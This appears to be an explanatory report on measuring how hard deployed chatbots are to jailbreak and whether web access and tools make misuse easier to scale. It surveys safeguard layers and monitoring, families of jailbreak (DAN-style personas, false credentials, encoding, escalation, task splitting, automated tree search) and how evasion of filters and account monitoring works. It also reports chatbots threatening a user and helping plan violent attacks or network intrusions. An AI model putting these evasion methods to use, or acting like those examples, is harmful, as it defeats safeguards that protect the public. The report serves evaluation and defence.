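# How easily deployed chatbots can be jailbroken, and whether web access makes misuse easier to scale

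## What a deployed chatbot is and what to compare it with

A deployed chatbot is a language model that a company offers to the public as a service, together with the filters, tools and account rules around it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples. The model has learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, including material on poisons and fraud. Companies therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop harmful output or actions. A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

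The first question about a deployed chatbot is how much effort it takes to jailbreak. The second is whether a chatbot that can search the web, run code and act on other services lets one person do more harm than a chatbot that can only talk. How easily a chatbot can be jailbroken doesn't determine how much harm it can do. One that is easy to jailbreak may offer a criminal nothing beyond what a library holds, while one that resists almost everyone may do a great deal of damage the one time somebody succeeds, because it can also send email.

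Both problems are about as old as public chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users soon got round its refusals by asking it to play a character without rules. The best-known persona was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, notes that developers have since blocked DAN but that role-play can still work, particularly when combined with other techniques. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a chat mode in its Bing search engine that could search the live web. A Stanford student extracted its hidden instructions the next day. When a second student, who had published the same instructions, asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his post and produced threats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), a launch post of 23 March, then announced a web browser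 and a code interpreter for ChatGPT. At first the browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email and bypass safety restrictions.

### From the keyboard to the answer

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the model receives it along with other text. The company puts a system prompt in front of it, which sets out in ordinary prose the model's role and what it should decline. The input also includes earlier messages and any document or web page that the service has fetched. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the weaknesses of these applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. The system prompt is only text, so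 it cannot detect anything, and it works only to the extent that training has taught the model to give it weight.

Training is the next layer. Developers first train a model to predict internet text, then to imitate a smaller set of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The tendency to refuse comes mostly from the later stages and is stored in the same parameters as the knowledge that refusals are supposed to withhold.

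The model responds only to the text it is given, which includes no sign of the same person's other conversations unless the company supplies one. OpenAI now does. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send identical words to the same model and get different answers. This complicates testing, because an account that has sent a few hundred harmful requests may no longer be treated like a new customer's.

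A deployed chatbot combines its main model with classifiers, separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of violation. When a classifier flags a possible violation, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. It stops the answer entirely only in a narrow set of cases, so a user often cannot tell which layer produced a bland reply. An output filter also has to act before the user reads the text. OpenAI's developer documentation describes holding back the streamed answer to a suspect user until extra checks have passed.

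An output filter can examine the answer as well as the question, which helps because a heavily disguised request may still produce a recognisably harmful answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also mentions using classifiers on activations, the numbers a model computes while producing a reply, to detect cyber abuse. But NIST warns that attackers can target detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

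Account monitoring is the slowest layer, but it covers the widest range of activity. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence operation even when each message looks innocent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag a conversation and trained staff who then read it in context, including the user's pattern of behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the flag or ban the user and their other accounts. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

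Monitoring of this kind usually cannot take back an answer that has already gone out, but it can interrupt an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Any single variation may look like bad typing until it is seen alongside the others in a log. Tests that try each prompt once from a clean account leave out this monitoring, as do laboratory tests on the bare model.

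### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST treats a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the system's primary user tries to get around the restrictions on its output and needs only the ability to send it queries. People also use the word more loosely, which makes measurements unreliable.

A chatbot may give a harmful answer to a plain request, without anyone having defeated a safeguard. Either there was no safeguard for that subject, or it failed without any trick, or the company allows answers that the critic would not. OpenAI, for example, aims to allow factual and historical discussion of violence while leaving out operational detail, and it admits that the boundary can be subtle. Testers can account for this by sending every request in its plain form first. If a chatbot answers 30 of 100 harmful requests with no trick, and the same 30 plus another 20 with one, the trick accounts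 for only 20. Saying that the jailbreak "works half the time" would wrongly include the 30 requests that the chatbot answers without it.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, and the user is often the victim. Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, was complaining by March 2024 that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking, which he considers a different thing (Willison, 2024). The confusion is understandable, because both attacks exploit the fact that a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. But they call for different remedies. Banning the user is a sensible response to a jailbreak, but it is pointless after an injection because the attacker is someone else.

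Another comparison is with models whose safeguards someone has removed. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (its "weights") anyone can download and then run or alter outside the developer's control, for example by retraining the model until it stops refusing. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. It requires control over the model itself, whereas a jailbreak requires only access to a text box. Once the model has been altered, the user can make harmful requests plainly, without a jailbreak. The distinction is slightly blurred because some companies sell fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's own examples, for models they host, and NIST also counts attacks through that service as fine-tuning circumvention.

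GAO groups nearly all of these under "malicious use", including criminals modifying systems and even some cases where a chatbot fails to discourage self-harm. Such a broad category is reasonable for a briefing to legislators, but it means that a figure for malicious use is not a jailbreak rate.

### Four arrangements

The same model can run in a plain chat window or as an agent, which works in a loop, choosing actions, seeing their results and continuing towards a goal. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search, a code interpreter, a hosted shell (a command line on OpenAI's machines) and computer use among the tools the model supports. An evaluator can therefore change the tools while keeping the model fixed. Later sections compare the following arrangements.

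| Arrangement | Who holds the logs | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat only | The provider; for some business customers, the customer | The provider, and any company whose product contains the chatbot |
| Hosted, with web search | The same, plus search services and websites for whatever reaches them | The same; a website can also refuse the visit |
| Hosted, with code execution and the power to act | The same, plus each outside service on which the model acts | The same; the provider can also stop a task or withdraw one tool, and an outside service can close its own door |
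| Downloaded weights on the user's own machine | The user, if anyone | Nobody, as far as the model itself is concerned |

When a member of the public uses hosted chat, the provider keeps the conversation. For businesses, retention was disputed through much of 2026. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing. Filters on single requests still work under such a contract, but monitoring that compares many requests loses the data it needs. From 9 June 2026 Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its strongest models, on every platform that offers them. In August OpenAI chose to keep zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a preview of an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions without giving staff access to the text. Anthropic partly relaxed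 its position in September. Under the scheme in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account and the alerts go to the customer's staff, so at a large bank, for example, a bank employee may decide whether a suspicious pattern is misuse.

Many people also use these models through another company's product. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that these companies send a stable identifier for each end user so that it can block one person instead of the whole organisation. If an organisation that doesn't send identifiers makes repeated high-risk requests, OpenAI sends it a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic also lets companies choose whether to pass on user IDs.

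Web search spreads records of a chatbot's use beyond the provider. Anthropic cautions that zero data retention may not cover what third-party websites process during a search, so a site may keep a trace of a visit after the provider has discarded the conversation that prompted it. Letting a chatbot take actions spreads these records further and also gives the provider more places to intervene. Before launching its computer-use tool, Anthropic found that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, and it built in a way to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

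OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised behaviour by the model. OpenAI says that when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding agent, the user may be asked to review the action, while in the developer interface the task stops. User review is a good check on a model that has strayed from its user's wishes but a poor one on a user who wanted the harm, so stopping that user depends on the misuse classifiers and account rules. These questions matter more the longer an agent runs unattended. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents that are always on, to the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026).

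Almost none of these controls apply to downloaded weights. The model keeps any refusal training the developer gave it until somebody removes that training, but there is no provider's filter and no account to close. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall copies already made. If a cloud company runs the same open-weight model as a public service, however, that service is a hosted chatbot, and the company has the logs and can shut it off.

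The phrase "closed, offline" is ambiguous. It may mean a hosted chatbot whose weights the company keeps private and which cannot search the web, or it may mean a model downloaded to a disconnected laptop. The company can monitor the hosted chatbot and end a user's access to it, but no one can do either remotely with the model on the laptop. A downloaded model also doesn't have to stay offline, since developers can build open-weight models into agents and into retrieval systems, which fetch documents for the model to read. If a search service then refused the user's queries, the model would still run. A finding that a "connected" model is more dangerous than an "offline" one is therefore hard to interpret unless the study specifies which kind of offline model it used, because a model on a laptop differs from a hosted agent in its safeguards and oversight as well as its tools.

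### Baselines

The time it takes to jailbreak a chatbot measures how well its safeguards hold up. Whether the jailbreak makes other people less safe depends on what the attacker could have done without that chatbot. Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use.

The obvious comparison for a chatbot's information is a search engine. If the first page of search results contains the same instructions, the jailbreak shows that the company broke a promise but adds little danger. The chatbot may still save time or fill in a missing step, so the comparison has to cover the whole task, not just whether the facts are public.

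Another chatbot is the natural comparison for effort, since an attacker can choose the most compliant one. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, with CNN. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and took ten popular chatbots through 18 scenarios, including school shootings and bombings. Eight of the ten were willing to help, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Companies have since replaced many of those models, so the ranking is out of date, but the spread between chatbots matters more than the ranking. When eight services will help, the difficulty of jailbreaking one of the other two is better evidence about that company than about the risk to the public. An open-weight model with its refusals removed is the extreme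 case, because it takes no effort to jailbreak and only the quality of its help is left to compare.

The question about web access and tools also requires a comparison with the same model when its tools are off. If a hosted agent compiles contact details for 500 people in an afternoon, the gain is large compared with the chat-only version, which cannot look anybody up. Compared with a person using a search engine and a short script, the agent may save a few hours' labour. The first comparison isolates what the connection contributes, and the second shows whether a determined person needed it. GAO cites an academic finding that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing, fraud by deceptive email, by more than 95 percent. That figure compares using generative AI with doing without it, so it cannot show whether a hosted chatbot with web access makes phishing any cheaper than a chat-only one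 does, or than a downloaded model with the same tools.

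## Why safety training gives way, and the kinds of jailbreak a test should cover

There are too many jailbreaks to test them all, so evaluators usually choose which to test using an explanation of why jailbreaks work. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes in *Jailbroken*, and researchers still use them to classify jailbreaks.

Wei and colleagues call one cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a user can write a request that sets these aims against each other. Suppose a bookseller trains its chatbot not to give away the endings of detective novels. A user pastes in a pupil's summary that names the wrong murderer and asks the chatbot to correct every factual mistake. The chatbot must either leave the mistake in, which goes against its training to follow instructions, or reveal the ending, which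 goes against its safety training. Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. It answered 3% when they asked plainly, 25% when they added rules about wording that made an ordinary refusal hard to write, and none when they reversed those rules.

The other cause, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. If all the bookseller's training examples were in English, the chatbot might reveal the murderer to someone who asked in Welsh, because it learned Welsh from the internet but was trained to keep the secret only in English. Wei and colleagues found a real case in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could understand requests in Base64, and it answered about a third of the harmful ones. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't have this weakness because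 it mostly couldn't understand the requests.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because each new ability is something else for safety training to cover. Larger size also doesn't remove the competition between objectives, which they traced to what the training rewards. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, training rewarded answers that people preferred but also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting version, so some trade-off was built in. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it.

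All of this remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. More direct evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters researchers can inspect and change. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues set to zero the roughly one in 100,000 parameters that contributed most to harmful answers. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks and kept most of their other abilities. They could also still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks, which suggests that recognising harm and producing it depend partly on different parameters. A little retraining on harmful examples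 largely restored the harmful answers, so the models had kept the knowledge needed to produce them.

### Six families

Published lists group jailbreaks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) counts seven families, while *JailBound* (2026) puts hybrids of several tactics in a separate category. The six families below cover most jailbreaks. The entries for skill and the best-placed layer are rough judgements.

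| Family | Main cause | Skill needed | Layer best placed to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas and fiction | Competing objectives | Very little, since users can copy one | Refusal training, then an output filter |
| Persuasion and false credentials | Disputed | Little beyond a plausible story | Account checks |
| Disguised or encoded wording | Mismatched generalisation | Little for a known disguise, more to invent one | A classifier that can read the disguise, or an output filter |
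| Gradual escalation | Probably both | Patience and some improvisation | A classifier that reads the whole conversation |
| Splitting a task into innocent parts | Mismatched generalisation if the model reassembles the parts | Enough knowledge to divide the task | Account monitoring |
| Automated search by another model | Whichever the search happens upon | Programming to build, much less to run | Account monitoring |

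**Personas and fiction.** A jailbreak can ask a model to play a character who would answer a harmful request. The model's training to follow instructions, including the instruction to stay in character, then conflicts with its training to refuse. Developers can train against this. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of April 2023, refused every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request phrased in the same way, and other methods still worked on it. Input filters have a harder task, because most jailbreak prompts that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied in *Do Anything Now* were close in meaning to ordinary requests for games and stories. An output filter has the advantage of being able to check the model's answer.

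**Persuasion and false credentials.** The user gives the chatbot a reason to help, such as a profession, an emergency or a research project. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a case from April in which researchers at the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if they said they were testing its defences. They reported this to Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. No classifier can tell from the text alone whether the user has the job they claim, so the best evidence is who holds the account and what they have asked for in other conversations.

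Researchers disagree about why appeals to research or education work as jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes them to competing objectives. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) treat the success of similar appeals as evidence of mismatched generalisation, because the models refused a blunt request but answered an equivalent one that gave a respectable purpose. Both explanations fit, and a tester who sees only the models' answers can't tell which is right. The two causes are therefore more useful for checking a test's coverage than for diagnosing a particular failure.

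**Disguised or encoded wording.** This family of jailbreaks has changed the most. When Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested three leading models with swapped characters and broken-up phrases in early 2026, the models leaked less than they did when asked plainly. Claude remarked on the attempt before refusing. Euphemisms worked somewhat better than plain requests, and The Star reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems with elaborate verse. Disguising a request's spelling now seems to make models more cautious, but disguising its meaning can still work.

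**Gradual escalation.** The user starts with something harmless and moves towards the real request over several turns. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a well-known version, Crescendo, in which the user keeps referring back to the model's own replies. Both causes plausibly contribute, since a refusal after several cooperative answers breaks the pattern of the text so far, and safety training that consists mostly of single messages would cover long conversations poorly. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that filters trained to spot harmful content have little to detect in the intermediate steps, because the intent is spread over turns that each look benign.

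The method doesn't take much expertise. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack a small Italian model. The students produced 1,364 adversarial conversations, about 28 each, with an average of three adversarial prompts per conversation. The model was much weaker than a commercial chatbot, so the exercise is better evidence of how quickly amateurs can produce attempts than of how often they would succeed against ChatGPT.

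**Splitting a task into innocent parts.** A test can easily miss one of the two versions of this method. *JailMeter* lists the version in which the user spreads fragments of a harmful question over several turns, then has the model put them together and answer. The conversation then contains the whole question, so a classifier can find it. In the other version, the user asks several questions that are each acceptable and combines the answers without the model's help. The model has not failed to refuse anything it should have refused, because each request was acceptable on its own. The user could also ask each question in a new conversation or use different companies' chatbots. Only monitoring that links requests over time has much chance of detecting this, and a provider cannot see what the user asked its competitors' chatbots.

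**Automated search.** An attacker can also have a program, often a second language model, propose jailbreaks, score the results and improve the best ones. The attacker doesn't need to know why safeguards fail. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call existing automated methods slow and expensive. One well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A provider should easily spot that much traffic from one account. But the attacker may be able to run the search on an open-weight model on their own computer and try only the resulting jailbreak on the provider's model.

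Testing these families one at a time understates what a user can do by combining them. Wei and colleagues' best combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the 32 requests, while none of the components they tested separately got answers to more than 50%. One explanation, from *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, is that techniques a model has learned to resist individually may together produce a request unlike anything in its safety training. A test should therefore include some combinations, even though nobody can try them all.

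### The shared prompts of 2023

Many tests still draw on jailbreaks that users posted online in ChatGPT's first year. Shen and colleagues made the largest early study of them, collecting 1,405 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Most of the people who posted them were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 632 posted jailbreaks only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

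A user in 2023 needed hardly any skill to jailbreak a chatbot, because the best of these prompts were public. Five of them succeeded on more than 95% of questions with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. These success rates somewhat overstate the prompts' effect, because the 13 forbidden topics included legal opinions and financial advice, which the models often gave without a jailbreak.

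After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still succeeded 48% of the time on the updated model, and when Shen and colleagues changed one word in ten, that rose to 86%. OpenAI seems to have blocked something close to the exact texts, and the weakness behind them remained.

Much of that activity has since disappeared, including DAN. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that Reddit had banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the forums Shen and colleagues drew on, and that X's new terms would forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. According to The Star, some methods still circulate widely, while other people keep theirs private so that companies cannot close the loophole. Some Discord users were already asking others to keep prompts off public sites in 2023. Because of this secrecy, a public archive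 is now a poor sample of what a skilled attacker has, and a chatbot's resistance to all 1,405 prompts shows only that its developer has dealt with some well-known old ones.

### Counting partial answers

In a more recent study, from February 2026, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried to cover several families of jailbreak at once. They put 81 harmful requests to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both plainly and in up to 13 altered forms. Each test was a single message, and there were 3,312 tests in all. They sorted the techniques by the safeguard each was meant to evade, imagining four checkpoints in a row that examine the wording of the request, its intent, the wording of the answer and what the answer would enable.

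Their grader gave each answer a level from 0, a full refusal, to 3, full compliance. The attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time on a yes/no count, which treats only level 3 as a success, and 52.7% on a weighted count, which gives each answer a third of a point per level. The 30-point difference comes from partial answers. About 42% of the answers were at level 2, meaning that the model supplied most of what the request sought, and these added 28 points. About 7% were at level 1, with only a few details, and these added a little over 2.

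Nearly all of the gap therefore depends on how an evaluator treats level 2. Counting those answers as full successes would raise the reported rate from 22.6% on the strict count to about 64%. The choice also affects which techniques look dangerous. Respectable framings such as research or fiction got full compliance from Claude only 3% of the time, barely more than plain requests did, but Claude's weighted score for them was 45%.

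Jailbreak success varied by checkpoint. Disguising the wording of a request had a weighted success rate of 13%, about the same as making the request plainly. The rate was about 60% for framings that hid the intent and 72 to 79% for techniques aimed at the output stage.

This does not show that output filters are the weakest part of a deployed chatbot. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge that the techniques aimed at the output also disguised the user's intent, so their scores combine two effects. They also describe the checkpoints as an abstraction, since refusal training affects every stage at once. They sent their requests through the developer interface and could not see which filters, if any, were running. They did not test whether a separate safety classifier would have caught the answers that got through.

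The grading is also open to doubt. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, was one of the three models under test, although it agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers. In one example, the original request was for a fake news article about a political candidate. The altered version produced a scheme for detecting misinformation campaigns that also described how such campaigns work. The grader scored this as full compliance, but a company might well allow that answer. The 52.7% is a good reason to record partial leaks, but some of those leaks may be information that the safeguards were never meant to withhold.

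### Fixed or adaptive attacks

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju used fixed attacks, which they wrote in advance, applied once each and did not revise after a refusal. Fixed attacks are easy to repeat, and using the same ones on every model lets an evaluator compare two companies' chatbots, or this month's version of a chatbot with last month's. But they don't test what happens when a real user gets a refusal and tries something else. Developers can also train their models on any public set of attacks, as the history of the 2023 prompts suggests.

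An adaptive attack changes in response to the safeguard, but researchers use the term for quite different amounts of effort. *Jailbroken* counts an adaptive attack as successful if at least one of 28 prepared methods works on a given request, which imitates a user working through a list. By that measure, the attack succeeded on all 32 requests with both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Nasr and colleagues use the term for a much more demanding attack, in which the attacker studies a particular defence and puts substantial resources into getting round it.

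"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, attacking each with a method chosen and tuned for it. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence, which retrained a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the tests where the two could be compared, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

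These results are closer to what a determined user could achieve, but they do not measure how hard that user would have to work. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. When they attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score, which a ChatGPT user never sees. They also tested each defence in isolation, while a provider has other layers. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that getting past one of Claude's protections does not get past the rest. However, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters. They still consider filters worth having, because filters stop some unsophisticated attempts.

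Results from adaptive tests are also hard to compare. If a clever tester jailbreaks one chatbot in an hour and a tired tester fails to jailbreak another in a day, the difference may be due to the testers. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the 12 defences, because they followed a different test procedure for each.

An evaluator who wants to rank chatbots, or to check whether an update has made one worse, should use a fixed set of tests that includes a plain version of every request and some unpublished attacks. Adaptive attacks test whether a chatbot would withstand someone who keeps trying, but their results mean little without a record of who attacked, for how long and with what access. An evaluator with a week could reasonably run the fixed set on the first day and give most of the remaining time to adaptive attacks on the chatbots that did best, because Nasr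 and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break once somebody tried something new.

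## Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes

Evaluators measure how hard a chatbot is to jailbreak by the share of attacks that succeed, the number of attempts or turns before one does, the hours an expert spends, or the money an attacker would pay. A chatbot that looks strong on one of these measures can look weak on another.

The effort can be zero in any of these units, as it was with most of the chatbots that the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested with CNN. How often this happens depends on the subject. Leading models refused almost all the technical requests about chemical weapons and explosives that Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) made without a jailbreak in *AI Security Leaderboard*. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even within a single category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests directly.

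### Success rates

To account for requests that need no jailbreak, the *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, defines a "resilience gap" as the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack. A chatbot that answers safely 95% of the time without an attack and 75% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 points. A chatbot that goes from 40% to 38% has a gap of only 2 points, although it is less safe in both conditions. Because the gap measures only the effect of the attacks, it has to be read alongside the share of safe answers without an attack.

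The success rate under attack also depends on what the evaluator counts as an attempt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used an automated tool called HackAgent to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Some attacks were fixed disguises, such as encodings or a DAN-style persona, and others were adaptive. The most successful adaptive attack was a tree search, in which an uncensored open-weight model wrote several candidate prompts, dropped the weak ones and developed the promising ones based on the target's replies.

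The fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while tree search succeeded in 8.5% and 5.0%. These rates exaggerate the difference, because Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted each as an attempt, but counted a whole tree search as one. In another of the adaptive methods, a single attempt could include up to 96 prompts, from 12 rounds of rewriting in each of eight parallel streams. Counted more fairly, by request, the disguises worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests to Opus 4.8, or about 1%, since they produced 80 harmful answers. Tree search was still more than eight times as successful, so adapting to refusals seems to help a great deal against these models.

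Franco later added a newer model, Fable 5.1, and had a panel of five models from different companies judge every apparent success. The table combines results from tree search and a second method, in which the attacker model rewrites a request once in a persuasive form and never sees the reply. Only the last two rows show results for each method separately.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
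|---|---|---|---|
| Success if at least one judge calls the answer harmful | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| Success if at least four judges do | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Success if all five do | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

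Requiring more judges to agree lowers Opus 4.8's rate from 10.4% to 1.4%, even though its answers are the same. Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three models under the most lenient rule, but Fable 5.1 is the weakest once three or more judges must agree. GPT-6 Astra Pro judged about two thirds of the candidate answers harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only a fifth, so if the judges must be unanimous, the result depends almost entirely on Gemini's judgments.

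Franco argues from the lower rows that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes mostly from replying less often. That is a fair point about how the model behaves when it does reply, but the figures that include empty replies are more useful for measuring an attacker's effort, because an attacker who gets nothing back has failed, whatever the reason. Reply rates explain the persuasion result less easily, because even among attempts that got a reply, Fable 5.1 complied after a single reframing far more often than its predecessor did.

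Some of that change may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two and did not rerun the earlier tests with it. A stronger attacker should have raised the success rate for every kind of request, but under tree search Fable 5.1 was about half as likely as Fable 5 to comply with harmful requests involving child safety. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the change more than its size, which seems right.

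An average over 7,826 requests also depends on which requests are in the set. Franco's set ranges from ransomware to insults and trademark misuse. Attempts about phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time against Opus 4.8, but never or almost never against the two Fable models. Attempts about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. A company worried about hackers would therefore rank the three models differently from one that runs a counselling service, and the average would be of little use to either.

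### Attempts and turns

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when attempts take little effort. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for this in a test against attackers that converse with the model and change their strategy over several turns. If the attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

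Real attempts are not independent. A request that has failed 50 times is probably one of the harder ones, so the 51st attempt is likely to fail too. Franco's tree searches fit this pattern. About half of the apparent successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, and the gains had fallen sharply by the third. The 63% is therefore too high for somebody repeating one approach, although it may be closer for somebody who can keep finding new ones. The searches stopped after three steps, so they cannot show how much a patient attacker would gain from a hundredth.

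The number of turns also leaves out failed conversations and the time spent preparing prompts. A jailbreak that succeeds in one message may have taken a month to write. Franco's "steps" also differ from ordinary turns, because one step of a tree search may send several prompts. A claim that a chatbot can be jailbroken "within five turns" could mean that a novice typed five messages, or that a program discarded hundreds of conversations and kept one that was five turns long.

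### Expert hours

Effort can be measured by the time an expert spends finding a jailbreak, including failed conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests safeguards with leading companies, timed its specialists as they looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works across most requests in a domain. The first model took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

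The comparison is good evidence of progress, but the two times include different kinds of work. On the first model, the specialist found and applied a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it. On the second, no known attack was enough, so the specialist had to develop a new one. Part of the 40-fold increase therefore comes from blocking known attacks, and that part could disappear once somebody publishes a method that works on the second model.

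Each time also comes from a single search, so it depends partly on luck. If a jailbreak took seven hours on average and were equally likely to turn up at any moment, about 13% of searches would end within the first hour. A 40-fold difference is too large to dismiss as luck, but a difference between five hours and seven would mean very little.

An hour of an expert's time is not a fixed amount of effort. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the institute's team asking a chatbot for the recipe for a lethal mixture. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. A person without that program would need far longer, and the institute expects a novice to take much more time than its staff. Xander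 Davies, who leads the team, calls time "a pretty rough metric". In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) adds that attackers have become more sophisticated each time safeguards improved, so the effort an hour represents also changes from year to year.

This makes it hard to see a trend in the more recent timings. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including agentic tasks. That is an hour less than the earlier figure, but the earlier figure was for biology, and the team had more practice by the time it tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI later changed its safeguards, and the institute couldn't verify the final version.

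In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break open-weight models. The gap between six hours and weeks may come from differences in the tools, the experts or the standard of success, and no published test has held these constant.

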